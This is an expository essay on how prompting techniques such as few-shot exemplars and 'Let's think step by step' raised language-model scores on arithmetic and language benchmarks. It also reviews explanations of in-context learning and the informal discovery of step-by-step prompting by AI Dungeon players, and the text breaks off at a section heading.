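# Chain-of-thought and other prompting techniques as capability gains found by trial

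## Frozen models, prompts and the question of understanding

A language model is a program that continues text, and a prompt is the text a user gives it to continue. Between 2020 and 2022, users and researchers found that modest changes to the prompt, or to how they collected the answers, let models solve problems they had previously failed. Some people put a few solved examples before the question. Others asked for the working before the answer, or asked the same question many times and took the most common result. None of this involved retraining, which is why it matters to a larger argument about whether people or machines can improve an AI system without understanding how it works inside.

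### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which may be short words, parts of longer words or punctuation marks. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens. Software splits the prompt into tokens and turns each one into a list of numbers. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, about a hundred in the largest models of the early 2020s. Each layer mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones and does arithmetic with the model's weights, the numbers set during training. The largest GPT-3 has 175 billion weights. The stack outputs one score for every token in the vocabulary. The software uses those scores to pick a token, adds it to the end of the text and runs another pass for the next token, so a fifty-token answer takes fifty passes.

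A model runs every token through the same number of layers, however hard the question. The token after "2 + 2 =" gets the same depth of computation as the token after a long word problem ending in "The answer is". To run more passes in sequence, the model has to produce more tokens.

The choice of token depends on a setting called temperature, *T*. If token *i* has score *z*ᵢ, its probability is exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) divided by the sum of exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*) over all tokens *j*. With only two tokens, scored 2 and 1, the first comes up 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 81% of the time at 0.7. The formula is undefined at 0, so the software takes the top-scoring token, and the same prompt gives the same answer each time (researchers call this greedy decoding). Low temperatures are suited to making a single best guess, and raising the temperature makes repeated attempts more varied. In *Training Verifiers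 to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) used a temperature of 0 when the model made one guess per problem and 0.7 when it made a hundred. They chose both values by trying several and keeping what scored best.

A prompt is input, so it changes the numbers that flow through the layers but not the weights. *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima, Gu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example ("zero-shot" means with no solved examples in the prompt). The model was text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions. In the test question, Megan gets 11 pieces of Halloween candy from neighbours and 5 from her sister, and eats 8 a day. How long does the candy last? When the researchers asked for the number straight after the question, the model answered 3 days. When they put "Let's think step by step" where the answer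 would begin, the model wrote a few sentences of working, in which it added up 16 pieces and worked out that they would last two days at 8 a day, and then gave the correct answer, 2.

The same weights produced both answers. The extra words made a sentence of working more likely to come next than a bare number, and once "16" was in the text, every later pass through the model had it as input.

Prompting is usually contrasted with fine-tuning, which changes the model's weights. Cobbe and colleagues, for example, fine-tuned GPT-3 models on 7,500 solved problems, going through the full set twenty times. Those changes to the weights persist, whereas a prompt affects only the text it is part of. The next user who types a question without the extra words gets the old behaviour.

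### Two sets of school problems

Researchers measured most of the early gains on two collections of arithmetic word problems. The older one comes from Roy and Roth (2016), in *Solving General Arithmetic Word Problems*, who took 600 problems from a website of school worksheets, 100 for each of six combinations of operations, such as addition followed by subtraction, or multiplication with addition. Later papers call the set MultiArith. Megan's candy is typical of its problems: about thirty words, two operations, and no numbers that the solver has to ignore. Roy and Roth wrote a program that first decided which operation linked each pair of numbers and then assembled the sum, and it solved 45.2% of the set. An earlier system built on equation templates managed 2.3%. (Both faced a hard version of the test, in which the problems they had learned from never used the same combination of operations.)

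GSM8K is larger and harder. Cobbe and colleagues, at OpenAI, paid contractors to write 8,500 problems that take two to eight steps each, and judged that a bright middle-school student could solve them all. About 7,500 are for training and the rest for testing; the test file that Kojima and colleagues used holds 1,319. In one problem printed in the paper, Tina buys three 12-packs of soda for a party of six people. Half of them have 3 sodas each, two have 4 each, and one has 5. How many are left? Tina bought 3 × 12 = 36 sodas and the six people drank 9 + 8 + 5 = 22, which leaves 14.

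The printed solution gives 11 because its author added a stray 3 to the sodas drunk and got 25. Cobbe and colleagues had asked other contractors to re-solve every problem and estimated from the remaining disagreements that fewer than 2% were seriously broken. In a later audit, *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found errors in about 5% of GSM8K, including a problem about cows that has ten stalls in one sentence and twenty in the next. Flaws on that scale cannot account for a jump of thirty points, but they make differences near the top of the range hard to interpret.

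By early 2025, frontier models scored around 95% on GSM8K, and some developers had stopped reporting it, according to Vendrow and colleagues. Models had far more room to improve in 2022, when Kojima and colleagues tested text-davinci-002. Without an added phrase, it solved 17.7% of MultiArith problems and 10.4% of GSM8K problems. Adding "Let's think step by step" raised those scores to 78.7% and 40.7%. On MultiArith, that is an increase from about 106 to about 472 of 600 problems. The temperature was 0 throughout, so the gain was not due to lucky sampling.

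The starting scores call for some caution because they depend on how the model is asked for its answer. When the researchers changed only the words that asked for the final number, from "The answer (arabic numerals) is" to "The answer is", the MultiArith score without the phrase rose from 17.7% to 22.7%.

### Three meanings of "understanding"

Whether these gains came without understanding depends on what "understanding" means, and people in the debate use the word in at least three senses.

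The most modest kind of understanding is knowing that a certain phrase raises the score. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen phrases on MultiArith. "Let's think step by step." came first with 78.7%, and the single word "First," was close behind with 77.3%. "Let's think" on its own got 57.5%. "Don't think. Just feel." got 18.8% and "Abrakadabra!" 15.5%, both close to the model's score with no phrase at all. The list is enough to pick the best prompt, but it doesn't explain why "First," does nearly as well as a whole sentence, or why dropping "step by step" lowers the score by 21 points. Researchers use the term "behavioural" for this kind of knowledge, which links inputs to results. A program can collect it too. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) describes an automatic search that found a longer phrase, about working things out "in a step by step way to be sure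 we have the right answer". It raised the MultiArith score from 78.7% to 82.0%, or about twenty more problems.

A person might also know why written steps help in general. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) gave the name "chain of thought" to the intermediate reasoning steps a model writes before its answer. One possible explanation for why these steps help is that a model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps in sequence it can carry out in one pass. If a problem needs more, a model that must answer at once will fail, while a model that writes out its working gets a fresh pass for every token and has its earlier results in the text. This explanation also applies to models and problems that nobody has tried yet, and it could be wrong. If it is right, written steps should help a good deal on problems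 with several operations and very little on problems with one.

Kojima and colleagues found roughly this pattern. On two sets of easier problems that do not need several steps, the phrase raised one score by about three points and lowered the other by about three. The fit is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because other explanations predict the same pattern. A model might do better simply because its training text contained many worked solutions that ended in correct answers, and people mostly write out working for problems that need it.

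The most demanding sense of understanding, which researchers call mechanistic, is knowing which parts of the network produce the answer. For Megan's candy, that would mean pointing to the layers that pick out the 11 and the 5, and showing where the sum of 16 forms and how it reaches the division that follows. The usual test is to alter or switch off the suspected parts during a pass and see whether the answer changes in the expected way. Kojima and colleagues could not have had this understanding of text-davinci-002, because they could use the model only through OpenAI's paid interface, which returns text but does not give access to the weights. They also did not know the model's size, which OpenAI had not published, and they inferred the order of sizes within its family from the models' names.

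A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. An engineer could know many phrases that work but have no theory of why, while a theorist could prove that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot do certain calculations in one pass and still be unable to guess which sentence will get a given model to write out its steps. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) quotes a caution from Wei and colleagues that their result "does not answer whether the neural network is actually reasoning".

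### The dispute

Some writers hold that a system must understand its own workings before it can improve them, and that this gets harder as the workings grow more complex. This argument is known as the complexity brake. Others offer prompting as a counterexample. People who had never seen a model's weights, and could not have made sense of them, more than quadrupled its score on a set of arithmetic problems by adding five words to the prompt.

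Whether the counterexample works depends partly on which of the three meanings of understanding above is used. Mechanistic understanding was missing in the early cases, but if knowing a reliable rule about inputs and results counts as understanding, the people who wrote the prompts arguably had some and used it.

The disagreement is also about whether anything improved. In their survey of the field, Huang and Chang argue that prompting helps to draw out or use a model's reasoning ability but does not improve it, because the weights stay the same. On that view, the prompt exposed a latent capability, an ability the model already had but did not show when asked in the usual way. The reply is that people use a model together with a prompt, and the combination did improve, with a net gain of about 366 solved problems on MultiArith. Both sides can accept the test results and still disagree about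 what to call them.

The cases also differ from the argument about self-improvement, which concerns systems that improve themselves. In most of the early discoveries, a person made the improvement, using a lifetime's knowledge of how people solve sums.

Five questions make it possible to compare one discovery with another.

1. Did anyone predict the gain? A prediction in print, made beforehand and for a stated reason, would suggest that some understanding was at work. Forecasts from the time mostly concerned other routes. Cobbe and colleagues extended their fine-tuning results along a straight trend line, an exercise they themselves called naive, and estimated that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of GSM8K, about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3. But the same paper contains something closer to a hint. A model of 6 billion parameters that they had fine-tuned to write full solutions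 solved 20.6% of the test problems, and when they trained it to give the answer alone it solved 5.2%.

2. How did people find it? They might have stumbled on it, tried variants until one worked, reasoned their way to it from a theory, or left the search to a program. The routes can mix. Two of the sixteen phrases that Kojima and colleagues tested came from earlier papers, and in one of those papers nobody had measured what the phrase did.

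3. How large was the gain, and what did it cost? "Let's think step by step" needs no training and no solved examples, but Kojima and colleagues had to run the model twice for each problem, once for the working and once for the answer, and the working could run to 128 tokens where a bare answer takes a few. Methods that sample many answers multiply the bill by the number of samples. Comparisons with other methods need care as well. A fine-tuned GPT-3 had scored 33% on GSM8K, below the 40.7% that the phrase achieved, but the phrase was working on a later model with different training.

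4. Did an explanation come before the gain or after it? People can produce a plausible story for almost any result once they have seen it, so an explanation written afterwards counts for less until it has predicted something new.

5. Did the explanation lead to further gains? If researchers explained a technique and nothing better came of it, trial had done the practical work. If the explanation pointed them to improvements that trial had missed, understanding had a share in the progress, even if it arrived late.

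## Few-shot prompting in GPT-3

Few-shot prompting puts a few solved examples, or exemplars, in front of the real question. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, give two exemplars for sorting film reviews. With a new review at the end, they make a complete prompt:

```
Review: the greatest musicians. Sentiment: positive
Review: redundant concept. Sentiment: negative
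Review: a warm and funny film. Sentiment:
```

The prompt never states the task. The experimenter's software compares the model's scores for "positive" and "negative" as the next token and picks the word with the higher score. Without the first two lines, "mixed", "four stars" or a whole sentence would all be reasonable continuations. The two examples make a one-word verdict much more likely, and they may also help the model pick the right one. Researchers have found it hard to measure how much each effect contributes.

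The usual name for the effect is in-context learning, although the weights stay the same.

### Eight models and three ways of asking

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, measured how much exemplars help and whether they help larger models more. They trained eight models of the same design, from 125 million weights to the 175 billion of the full GPT-3, each on 300 billion tokens. They tested the models with three kinds of prompt. Zero-shot prompts contained an instruction in plain English and no exemplars, one-shot prompts added a single exemplar, and few-shot prompts included as many exemplars as would fit in the models' 2,048-token context window, typically 10 to 100. They drew the exemplars at random from each task's training questions. When a task had spare questions, they used them to test several numbers of exemplars and kept the number that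 scored best.

One of the tests was SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. With 32 exemplars per task, GPT-3 averaged 71.8. BERT-Large, an older model that other researchers had fine-tuned on about 125,000 examples, averaged 69.0, and the best fine-tuned system averaged 89.0. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 needed fewer than eight exemplars per task to overtake BERT-Large. GPT-3 was also about 500 times as large, so it needed far fewer labelled examples but far more computing.

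TriviaQA is a set of quiz questions, which GPT-3 had to answer without searching any documents. It got 64.3% right with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with 64. A fine-tuned system that could search 21 million documents had scored 68.0%.

For arithmetic, the team wrote ten tests of 2,000 problems each. The exemplars gave a question and its answer ("What is 48 plus 76?", then 124), with no working. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right, 80.2% of the three-digit additions, about a quarter of the four-digit problems and a tenth of the five-digit ones. On four-digit addition, it scored 4.0% with no exemplars, 14.0% with one and 25.5% in the few-shot condition. To check whether the model had memorised the sums, the researchers searched the training text for the three-digit additions in the test and found only 17 of the 2,000. Many wrong answers had a missing carried 1, which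 suggests errors in calculation more than in recall.

Exemplars did not help on every task. On WiC, the SuperGLUE task of deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4% with exemplars, no better than chance. None of the other phrasings the team tried did well. On a set of hard school science questions, GPT-3 scored 51.4% without exemplars and 51.5% with them.

### How the benefit grew with size

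Brown and colleagues published scores for all eight sizes. The table gives four of them, with the zero-shot score first in each pair and the few-shot score second. (The SuperGLUE figures come from development questions, so the last one differs a little from the 71.8 above.)

| Weights | SuperGLUE | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 40.6 / 50.2 | 4.2 / 7.0 | 1.8 / 5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 49.6 / 60.0 | 19.7 / 32.1 | 4.6 / 19.6 |
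| 13 billion | 54.4 / 66.9 | 41.8 / 57.5 | 8.2 / 33.5 |
| 175 billion | 58.2 / 73.2 | 64.3 / 71.2 | 14.4 / 41.5 |

On WebQuestions, another set of factual questions, the gain from exemplars rose from about 4 points for the smallest model to 27 for the largest. A model with 1.3 billion weights and 64 exemplars beat a model 135 times its size that had none. Researchers later used comparisons like this to estimate how much extra training compute would match the gain from a prompt. On TriviaQA, the gain rose from 3 points to 16 at 13 billion weights and then fell to 7, because the largest model already did well without exemplars. Brown and colleagues wrote that the gap "often grows" with size, which is consistent with both results.

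Some of the gain on SuperGLUE comes from how the test scored answers. Without exemplars, GPT-3 scored exactly 0% on WiC, where guessing would score about 50%. A zero on a yes-or-no task suggests that the answers were in the wrong form, not that the model lacked the knowledge. If the zero-shot models had scored 50% on WiC, their averages over the eight tasks would have been about 6 points higher. The gain from exemplars would still grow with model size, but it would shrink from 15 points to about 9 for the largest model and from 10 to about 3 for the smallest.

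In the LAMBADA test, a model must supply the last word of a passage. Nothing in the passage indicates that only one word is missing, so the model also gives weight to longer continuations. Brown and colleagues rewrote the passages as fill-in-the-blank exercises and put solved examples first. GPT-3's score rose from 76.2% to 86.4%, while the smallest model's fell by almost 20 points. Every model did worse with one solved example than with none, and Brown and colleagues suggested that the models may have needed several to recognise the pattern.

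The word puzzle results are harder to explain as a matter of form. In one puzzle, the researchers put a random punctuation mark or space between the letters of a word, as in "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n", and GPT-3 had to restore the word. It solved 8% with no examples, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred. Such puzzles are unlikely to appear in training text, and Brown and colleagues took the result as a sign that the model learned to solve them from the prompt. They thought the ability to translate, by contrast, must come from training. They placed few-shot prompting on a spectrum from recognising a familiar task to learning a new one, and left open where most tasks fall.

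### How far OpenAI expected the gain

OpenAI had already used prompts of this kind with GPT-2, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would begin to infer tasks from text and perform them without being trained to do so. Their reasoning was that web pages contain many tasks next to their solutions, such as a French phrase followed by its English translation in brackets, and a model that can translate will predict such text better.

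One of their tests used the internet habit of writing "TL;DR:" ("too long; didn't read") before a short summary. The researchers added those characters to the end of news articles, let GPT-2 continue, and kept the first three sentences it generated. Measured by word overlap with summaries that people had written, GPT-2 scored 21.4 with the added characters and 15.0 without them. The characters clearly changed what the model did, but the summaries were poor. Three random sentences from the article scored 21.0, and the best specialised system scored 32.8.

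To have GPT-2 translate, Radford and colleagues prompted it with example pairs, each written as an English sentence, an equals sign and the French sentence. From French into English, GPT-2 scored 11.5 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. The best system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5. GPT-2's score still surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove foreign-language pages from the training text and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

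Error in predicting text had fallen smoothly as models grew. Brown and colleagues thought it plausible that in-context learning would also improve strongly with size, because it draws on skills that a model stores in its weights, and they trained the 175-billion-weight model to find out. However, some researchers had argued that further scaling was not the way to make progress, after a doubling in model size added only 1.5 points on LAMBADA.

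The people who found the gain expected its direction, so few-shot prompting was not a lucky accident. The GPT-2 paper had described the general idea a year earlier. The more specific expectation about size appeared in the same paper as the results that confirmed it, so it is weaker evidence of foresight than an earlier forecast would be, and it included no numbers. It was based on a trend in test results and an argument about what web pages contain. Nobody derived it from how the network works, and Brown and colleagues described how few-shot learning works as an important unexplored question.

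### Surprises about order and labels

The order of exemplars can greatly affect accuracy, though it should hardly matter if exemplars tell the model what the task is. Lu and colleagues took four film-review exemplars, two positive and two negative, and tried all 24 possible orders on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes. Some orders gave over 85% accuracy and others about 50%, no better than guessing. Adding exemplars raised average accuracy, but results still varied with order.

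They looked for a rule that would pick out the good orders but found none. An order that scored 88.7% with the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2 scored 51.6% with the next size down. When they ranked the 24 orders by score for two sizes of GPT-3, the correlation between the rankings was 0.05, so an order's rank with the small model barely predicted its rank with the large one. They did find that with a bad order, the model gave nearly every review the same label.

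Size helped on some tasks. When the exemplars and their order were varied, the full GPT-3 averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. But on a task that asks whether a sentence is subjective or objective, it averaged 71.2%, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points.

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) replaced the correct labels in the exemplars with random ones, so that "the greatest musicians" might be labelled "negative". They tested six models, from 774 million weights to GPT-3, with two scoring methods each, on up to 26 datasets. Performance fell surprisingly little, by 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple choice.

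With two possible labels, about half of a random set will be right by chance, so Min and colleagues also tried labels that were all wrong. With only wrong labels in its exemplars, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, kept 97% of the benefit on multiple-choice questions. On classification it lost nearly 10 points but still did better than with no exemplars.

Other changes lowered scores more. When the researchers replaced the exemplar texts with random sentences from elsewhere, most of the set-ups they tested lost 3 to 16 points. When they replaced the labels with random English words, models that had to produce a label lost 5 to 16 points. The exemplars seemed to work mainly by showing what kind of text to expect, which answers were possible and how to lay them out. This would also explain why scores hardly improved beyond eight exemplars, since a model needs only a few to pick up a format.

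Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, found a limit to this. They reversed the labels, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and vice versa. Small models mostly kept giving the ordinary answer, but large ones tended to follow the reversed rule. Large models could also learn to use meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar". The two results are compatible because random labels follow no rule, so a model that can already recognize praise loses little by ignoring them, whereas reversed labels follow a rule that larger models were better at learning.

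### Explanations that came afterwards

One explanation treats few-shot prompting as a guess about which task the prompt is an instance of. Xie and colleagues, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, proposed it in November 2021, about a year and a half after GPT-3 appeared. In Min and colleagues' summary, the model uses the exemplars to recover a hidden concept that it met in training. With "task" for "concept", and a sum over all possible tasks, the formula is:

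P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

The last factor is how likely each task is given the prompt, and exemplars work by changing this probability. Suppose a model starts with a 20% chance that the task is to label sentiment, and each exemplar is five times as likely if that is the task than if it is not. The chance that the task is to label sentiment rises to 56% after one exemplar, 86% after two, and over 99% after four, so further exemplars barely change it.

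This account fits a good deal of the evidence. It explains why the benefit levels off early, and why wrong labels do little harm if the review texts and the words "positive" and "negative" are already enough to identify the task. It is less able to explain why the order of exemplars matters. If the exemplars are independent of each other once the task is fixed, the formula multiplies one factor for each exemplar, and the product is the same in any order. Xie and colleagues did see order effects in small models that they trained on artificial text, so trained models can behave differently from what the account predicts. Reversed labels are also hard to explain, because a task that hardly ever occurs in training should start with a very low probability.

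A second explanation is that the model, in a sense, trains on the exemplars as it processes them. Ordinary training uses gradient descent, which measures the error on some examples and moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces it. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald and colleagues argued that a model's layers can do something equivalent without changing any weights.

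The argument is easiest to follow with numbers in place of words. The exemplars are pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), where *i* runs from 1 to *n*, and the predictor is *y* = *wx*, with *w* starting at 0. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with step size *η*, gives *w* = (*η*/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, so the prediction for a new input *x* is (*η*/*n*) Σ *y*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ*x*). With the exemplars (1, 2) and (2, 4) and a step size of 0.4, *w* is 2 and the prediction for a new input of 3 is 6.

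The last sum compares the new input with each earlier input, weights each earlier answer by how well its input matches the new one, and adds up the results. An attention layer, the part of a language model that mixes information from earlier tokens into later ones, can compute a sum of this form if it leaves out one standard step that rescales the matches. Von Oswald and colleagues showed this by setting the weights of such a layer by hand. They also trained small models on the same type of problem and found that the trained models behaved much like the hand-built ones.

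GPT-3 differs greatly from these models because it has the rescaling step and learned from web pages and books rather than from rows of regression problems. The findings on exemplars also raise objections to the theory. A sum does not depend on the order of its terms, so a step that uses all the exemplars together cannot produce the differences that Lu and colleagues measured. Steps that take one exemplar at a time could, but the theory would then have to predict which orders are good. Every term also contains *y*ᵢ, and random labels of +1 and −1 tend to cancel out, which should reduce the model's accuracy to chance. A defender can answer that the step starts from a model that has already learned something about film reviews, and that one small step on bad labels does not erase it. But then most of the model's accuracy in Min and colleagues' experiments came from this earlier learning, and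 the theory describes a correction to it.

The idea is still under study. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) lists it as one of several research directions. In *Learning without Training* (2025), Dherin and colleagues took a more general approach. Suppose a layer with weights *W* receives the input *a* without exemplars and *a* + *d* with them. Then *W*(*a* + *d*) equals (*W* + Δ)*a*, where Δ = *Wda*ᵀ/|*a*|². The exemplars have the same effect on that layer as a particular change to its weights. This is true of any text in the prompt, including nonsense, so the identity alone is no help in choosing exemplars.

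The third explanation involves specific parts of the network called attention heads. Each attention layer contains many of these small units, and each looks back over the text in its own way. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson and colleagues described the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the score of whatever came after it. If the text contains "Gigamuru" and later "Giga", an induction head raises the score of "muru". These heads form during a short period early in training, when the models' ability to use their context also improves sharply, and for large models this shared timing was most of the evidence.

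Exact copying is not enough to classify film reviews. In the prompt at the start of this section, "Sentiment:" has already appeared twice, once before "positive" and once before "negative", so a head that only matches tokens has no basis for choosing between them. It would have to match the new review with the earlier one that is closer in meaning. Olsson and colleagues found heads that seem to match more loosely, but the explanation is weakest at the step from copying to classifying a review.

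*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) later tested this directly. It gave models artificial sequences of tokens to predict and switched off all their induction heads by setting the heads' output to zero. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights then did no better than chance. A model with 3 billion did much worse than before but stayed above chance. Switching off the same number of other heads, chosen at random, made little or no difference. This is the kind of mechanistic evidence that was missing in 2020, but it comes from artificial sequences and models far smaller than GPT-3. The 3-billion-weight result also suggests that larger models have other ways of using their context.

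Other recent work is about how the heads arise. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* gives a mathematical account of how training produces them in a simplified model, and shows that longer contexts delay them. *Phase Transitions in Attention* (2026) gives a Bayesian theory of how copying heads emerge. The three explanations could all be correct, since a network could use induction heads to do something that looks like guessing the task. But so far none of them predicts which of the 24 orders will work.

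### Whether the explanations led to better prompts

Lu and colleagues had noticed that bad example orders make a model give almost everything the same label, and they used this to find good orders. They had the model write its own imitation reviews, discarded the labels it gave them, and tested each order on the texts. For each order, they computed the entropy of the predicted labels, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of texts that get a given label. An even split between two labels scores 0.69, and a split of 95 to 5 scores 0.20. They kept the orders with the highest scores.

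For the 1.5-billion-weight GPT-2, this raised average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. Over eleven tasks and all the model sizes, the methods gave an average relative improvement of 13%. The full GPT-3 had less room to improve. On film reviews, a variant of the method left its average accuracy at 93.8%, compared with 93.9% before. The method also assumes that the model's answers should be spread roughly evenly across the labels, so it could pick a bad order for a task where nearly all the right answers are the same. It was based on observations of how bad orders fail, without a theory of how the model reads exemplars.

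Later methods for ordering exemplars have also relied mostly on trial. *Order Matters* (2025) reviews a range of them, including testing many orders on spare questions, rearranging the exemplars to suit each new question, and using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries orders and learns from the scores. In the paper's own experiments, which compare the effect of changing the order with that of changing the exemplars, orders that work well in general were still hard to identify.

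The task-inference account has led most clearly to a practical result. In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models* (2023), Xinyi Wang and colleagues started from the idea that a good exemplar makes the intended task easy to infer. They used a small model to score candidate exemplars by that standard and gave the best ones to larger models, which then classified text better than they did with randomly chosen exemplars. The explanation came after the discovery of few-shot prompting and led to a further gain, though the problem of how to order exemplars remained.

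## Step-by-step prompting, from AI Dungeon players to published papers

The arithmetic examples that Brown and colleagues used in their prompts gave each sum and its answer, with no working. In July 2020, less than two months after their paper came out, AI Dungeon players found that GPT-3 could solve sums it usually got wrong if it explained its steps. Academic papers on the same effect followed in late 2021 and 2022.

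### Arithmetic in a text game

AI Dungeon is a text adventure in which the player types what their character says or does and a language model writes what happens next. In 2020 one of its settings, Dragon, ran on GPT-3, so players could ask the model anything by writing the question into the story. The essayist Gwern (2021), in *NN Inner Monologue*, credits these players and early users of OpenAI's paid interface with discovering step-by-step prompting. They noticed that GPT-3 failed most simple multiplications when asked directly. If they set up a conversation with a character and had the character work through the problem one step at a time, they could get the right answer.

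Gwern's *‘inner monologue (AI)’ directory* links to a thread on 4chan's video-games board in which players talk to Holo, a wise wolf. It also links to a screenshot of arithmetic in a scenario built around Lilly, a character from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*, and to two posts from 17 July 2020 by the Twitter user KaryoKleptid. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) describes KaryoKleptid's experiments as dialogues that got GPT-3 to break problems into steps and follow set procedures, such as checking every possibility in turn.

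At least one player offered a theory on 4chan, remarking that a system based on human language would naturally need to be talked to like a person. Lara Translate's *The Strange Origin of AI's 'Reasoning' Abilities* reports the remark in its summary of Reisner's April 2026 Atlantic article on the episode. The theory is about text and the people who write it, so a player could hold it without knowing anything about layers or weights.

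Some retellings get the dates wrong. Nolan, in *4chan Users Discovered Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Before Google Did*, puts the games in 2022 and Google's paper in January 2024, but the games took place in 2020 and the paper came out in January 2022. The mistake matters because a player in the second half of 2022 could have read about the method first, while no paper on it existed in July 2020.

Zachary Robertson took a more deliberate approach in a 2020 post, where he tried to have GPT-3 add up a list of numbers by recursion, treating the sum of a list as its first item plus the sum of the rest. For the list 3, 5, 2, that is 3 + (5 + (2 + 0)), or 10. He began by asking the model, in a dialogue, how one might do this. The model's explanation of the first step was poor, but it recovered with further prompting. He then split the job between two sessions of the game, one that only returned the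 first item of a list and one that kept a running total. The first worked very well. The second could do small additions but struggled with large ones, and a full run needed two retries where the model gave no answer.

Readers quickly pointed out weaknesses. One thought that people would be most impressed by cases where much of the result came from the text the human had supplied. Another pasted in a similar opening question and got back the name of a made-up function. Robertson agreed that finding the right prompts had been hard and said he had almost quit several times.

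He did at least report his retries. A screenshot of a correct answer does not show how many attempts came before it. If a model gets a sum right one time in five, a player who allows five attempts has a 67% chance of seeing at least one correct answer (1 − 0.8⁵). A player who already knows the answer can also steer a dialogue towards it without meaning to, by asking again only when the character has gone wrong.

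In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell gathered these methods into a paper, noting that most of the knowledge about prompts had so far spread through blogs and social media. Their one measured experiment tested French-to-English translation. On a GPT-3 model that they took to have 13 billion weights, the prompt from OpenAI's paper had scored 22.4 BLEU without examples. A prompt that just labelled the two languages, with a colon after each, scored 33.3. Adding one example lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story. They concluded that examples mostly help a model locate a task it has already learned. Min and colleagues' later results with random labels made this view more plausible.

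Reynolds and McDonell offered a reason why written steps might help, but no scores. People often think a lot between writing one word and the next, and GPT-3, which was trained to predict the words, does badly at those points. They thought a prompt could partly get around this by having the model break a problem down before giving a verdict. They published this almost a year before the best-known paper on the subject. The idea came from thinking about how people write, and it would have been easy to test.

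### Models trained on written solutions

Researchers had been approaching the same idea through training. Ling and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written solutions and trained a network to produce both the solution and the answer. In the same line of work, Cobbe and colleagues found that a model did far better after training on full solutions than on bare answers.

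In *Show Your Work*, Nye and colleagues (2021) had models write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering. Long addition shows why this might help. To add 29 and 57 in columns, a person writes 6 for the units, carries 1, and gets 8 for the tens. GPT-3's wrong answers to long additions had often left out a carried 1. A scratchpad records the carried digit in the text, where later passes through the model can use it. According to Wei and colleagues, models using this method could add numbers of up to ten digits, evaluate polynomials and work out what a Python program would do. Nye and colleagues relied mainly on fine-tuning, though they also tried scratchpads in prompts.

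At about the same time, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety non-profit, announced its Visible Thoughts Project. It offered $200,000 for the first pieces of a new dataset and up to another $1 million to anyone who could produce it in bulk. Contributors were to write long adventures in the style of AI Dungeon and add the thoughts behind each passage. MIRI hypothesised that a model trained on such text would be easier to understand and perhaps more capable, although capability was not the aim.

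By the end of 2021, several groups expected written reasoning to be useful, and two of them had measurements. Their expectation was a prediction of sorts, based on experience with training and on analogy with people. But these projects mostly assumed that a model would need a large collection of examples to learn to write out its reasoning, and MIRI was ready to spend over a million dollars on such a collection.

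### One problem, three ways of asking

Wei and colleagues printed a GSM8K problem that shows what changes when a model writes out its steps. Mike plays ping pong for 40 minutes. He scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20. How many points does he score altogether?

The examples in a standard few-shot prompt show only the answers, without the steps, so the model has to produce the number immediately. In the pass that generates it, the layers must determine that "25% more" refers to the 4 points, multiply 4 by 1.25, add the resulting 5 to the original 4, and give the token "9" the top score, all without any intermediate results appearing in the text.

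LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, wrote about sixty words before its answer when its prompt included examples with worked reasoning. The first half mostly repeats the question. Then the model computes 4 × 1.25 = 5, states that Mike scored 5 points in the second 20 minutes, and gives the total as 9. The only new results are 5 and 9, and the model writes each one down as soon as it computes it.

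The researchers also tried exemplars that gave only an equation before the answer. LaMDA then wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6, which Wei and colleagues present as a case where the question was too hard to translate directly into an equation. The translation is wrong, since the 20 is a number of minutes and doesn't belong in the equation. LaMDA also made an arithmetic error. The equation as written equals 9, which is the right answer to the question, so correct arithmetic would have produced the right answer from a wrong equation.

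### Eight exemplars

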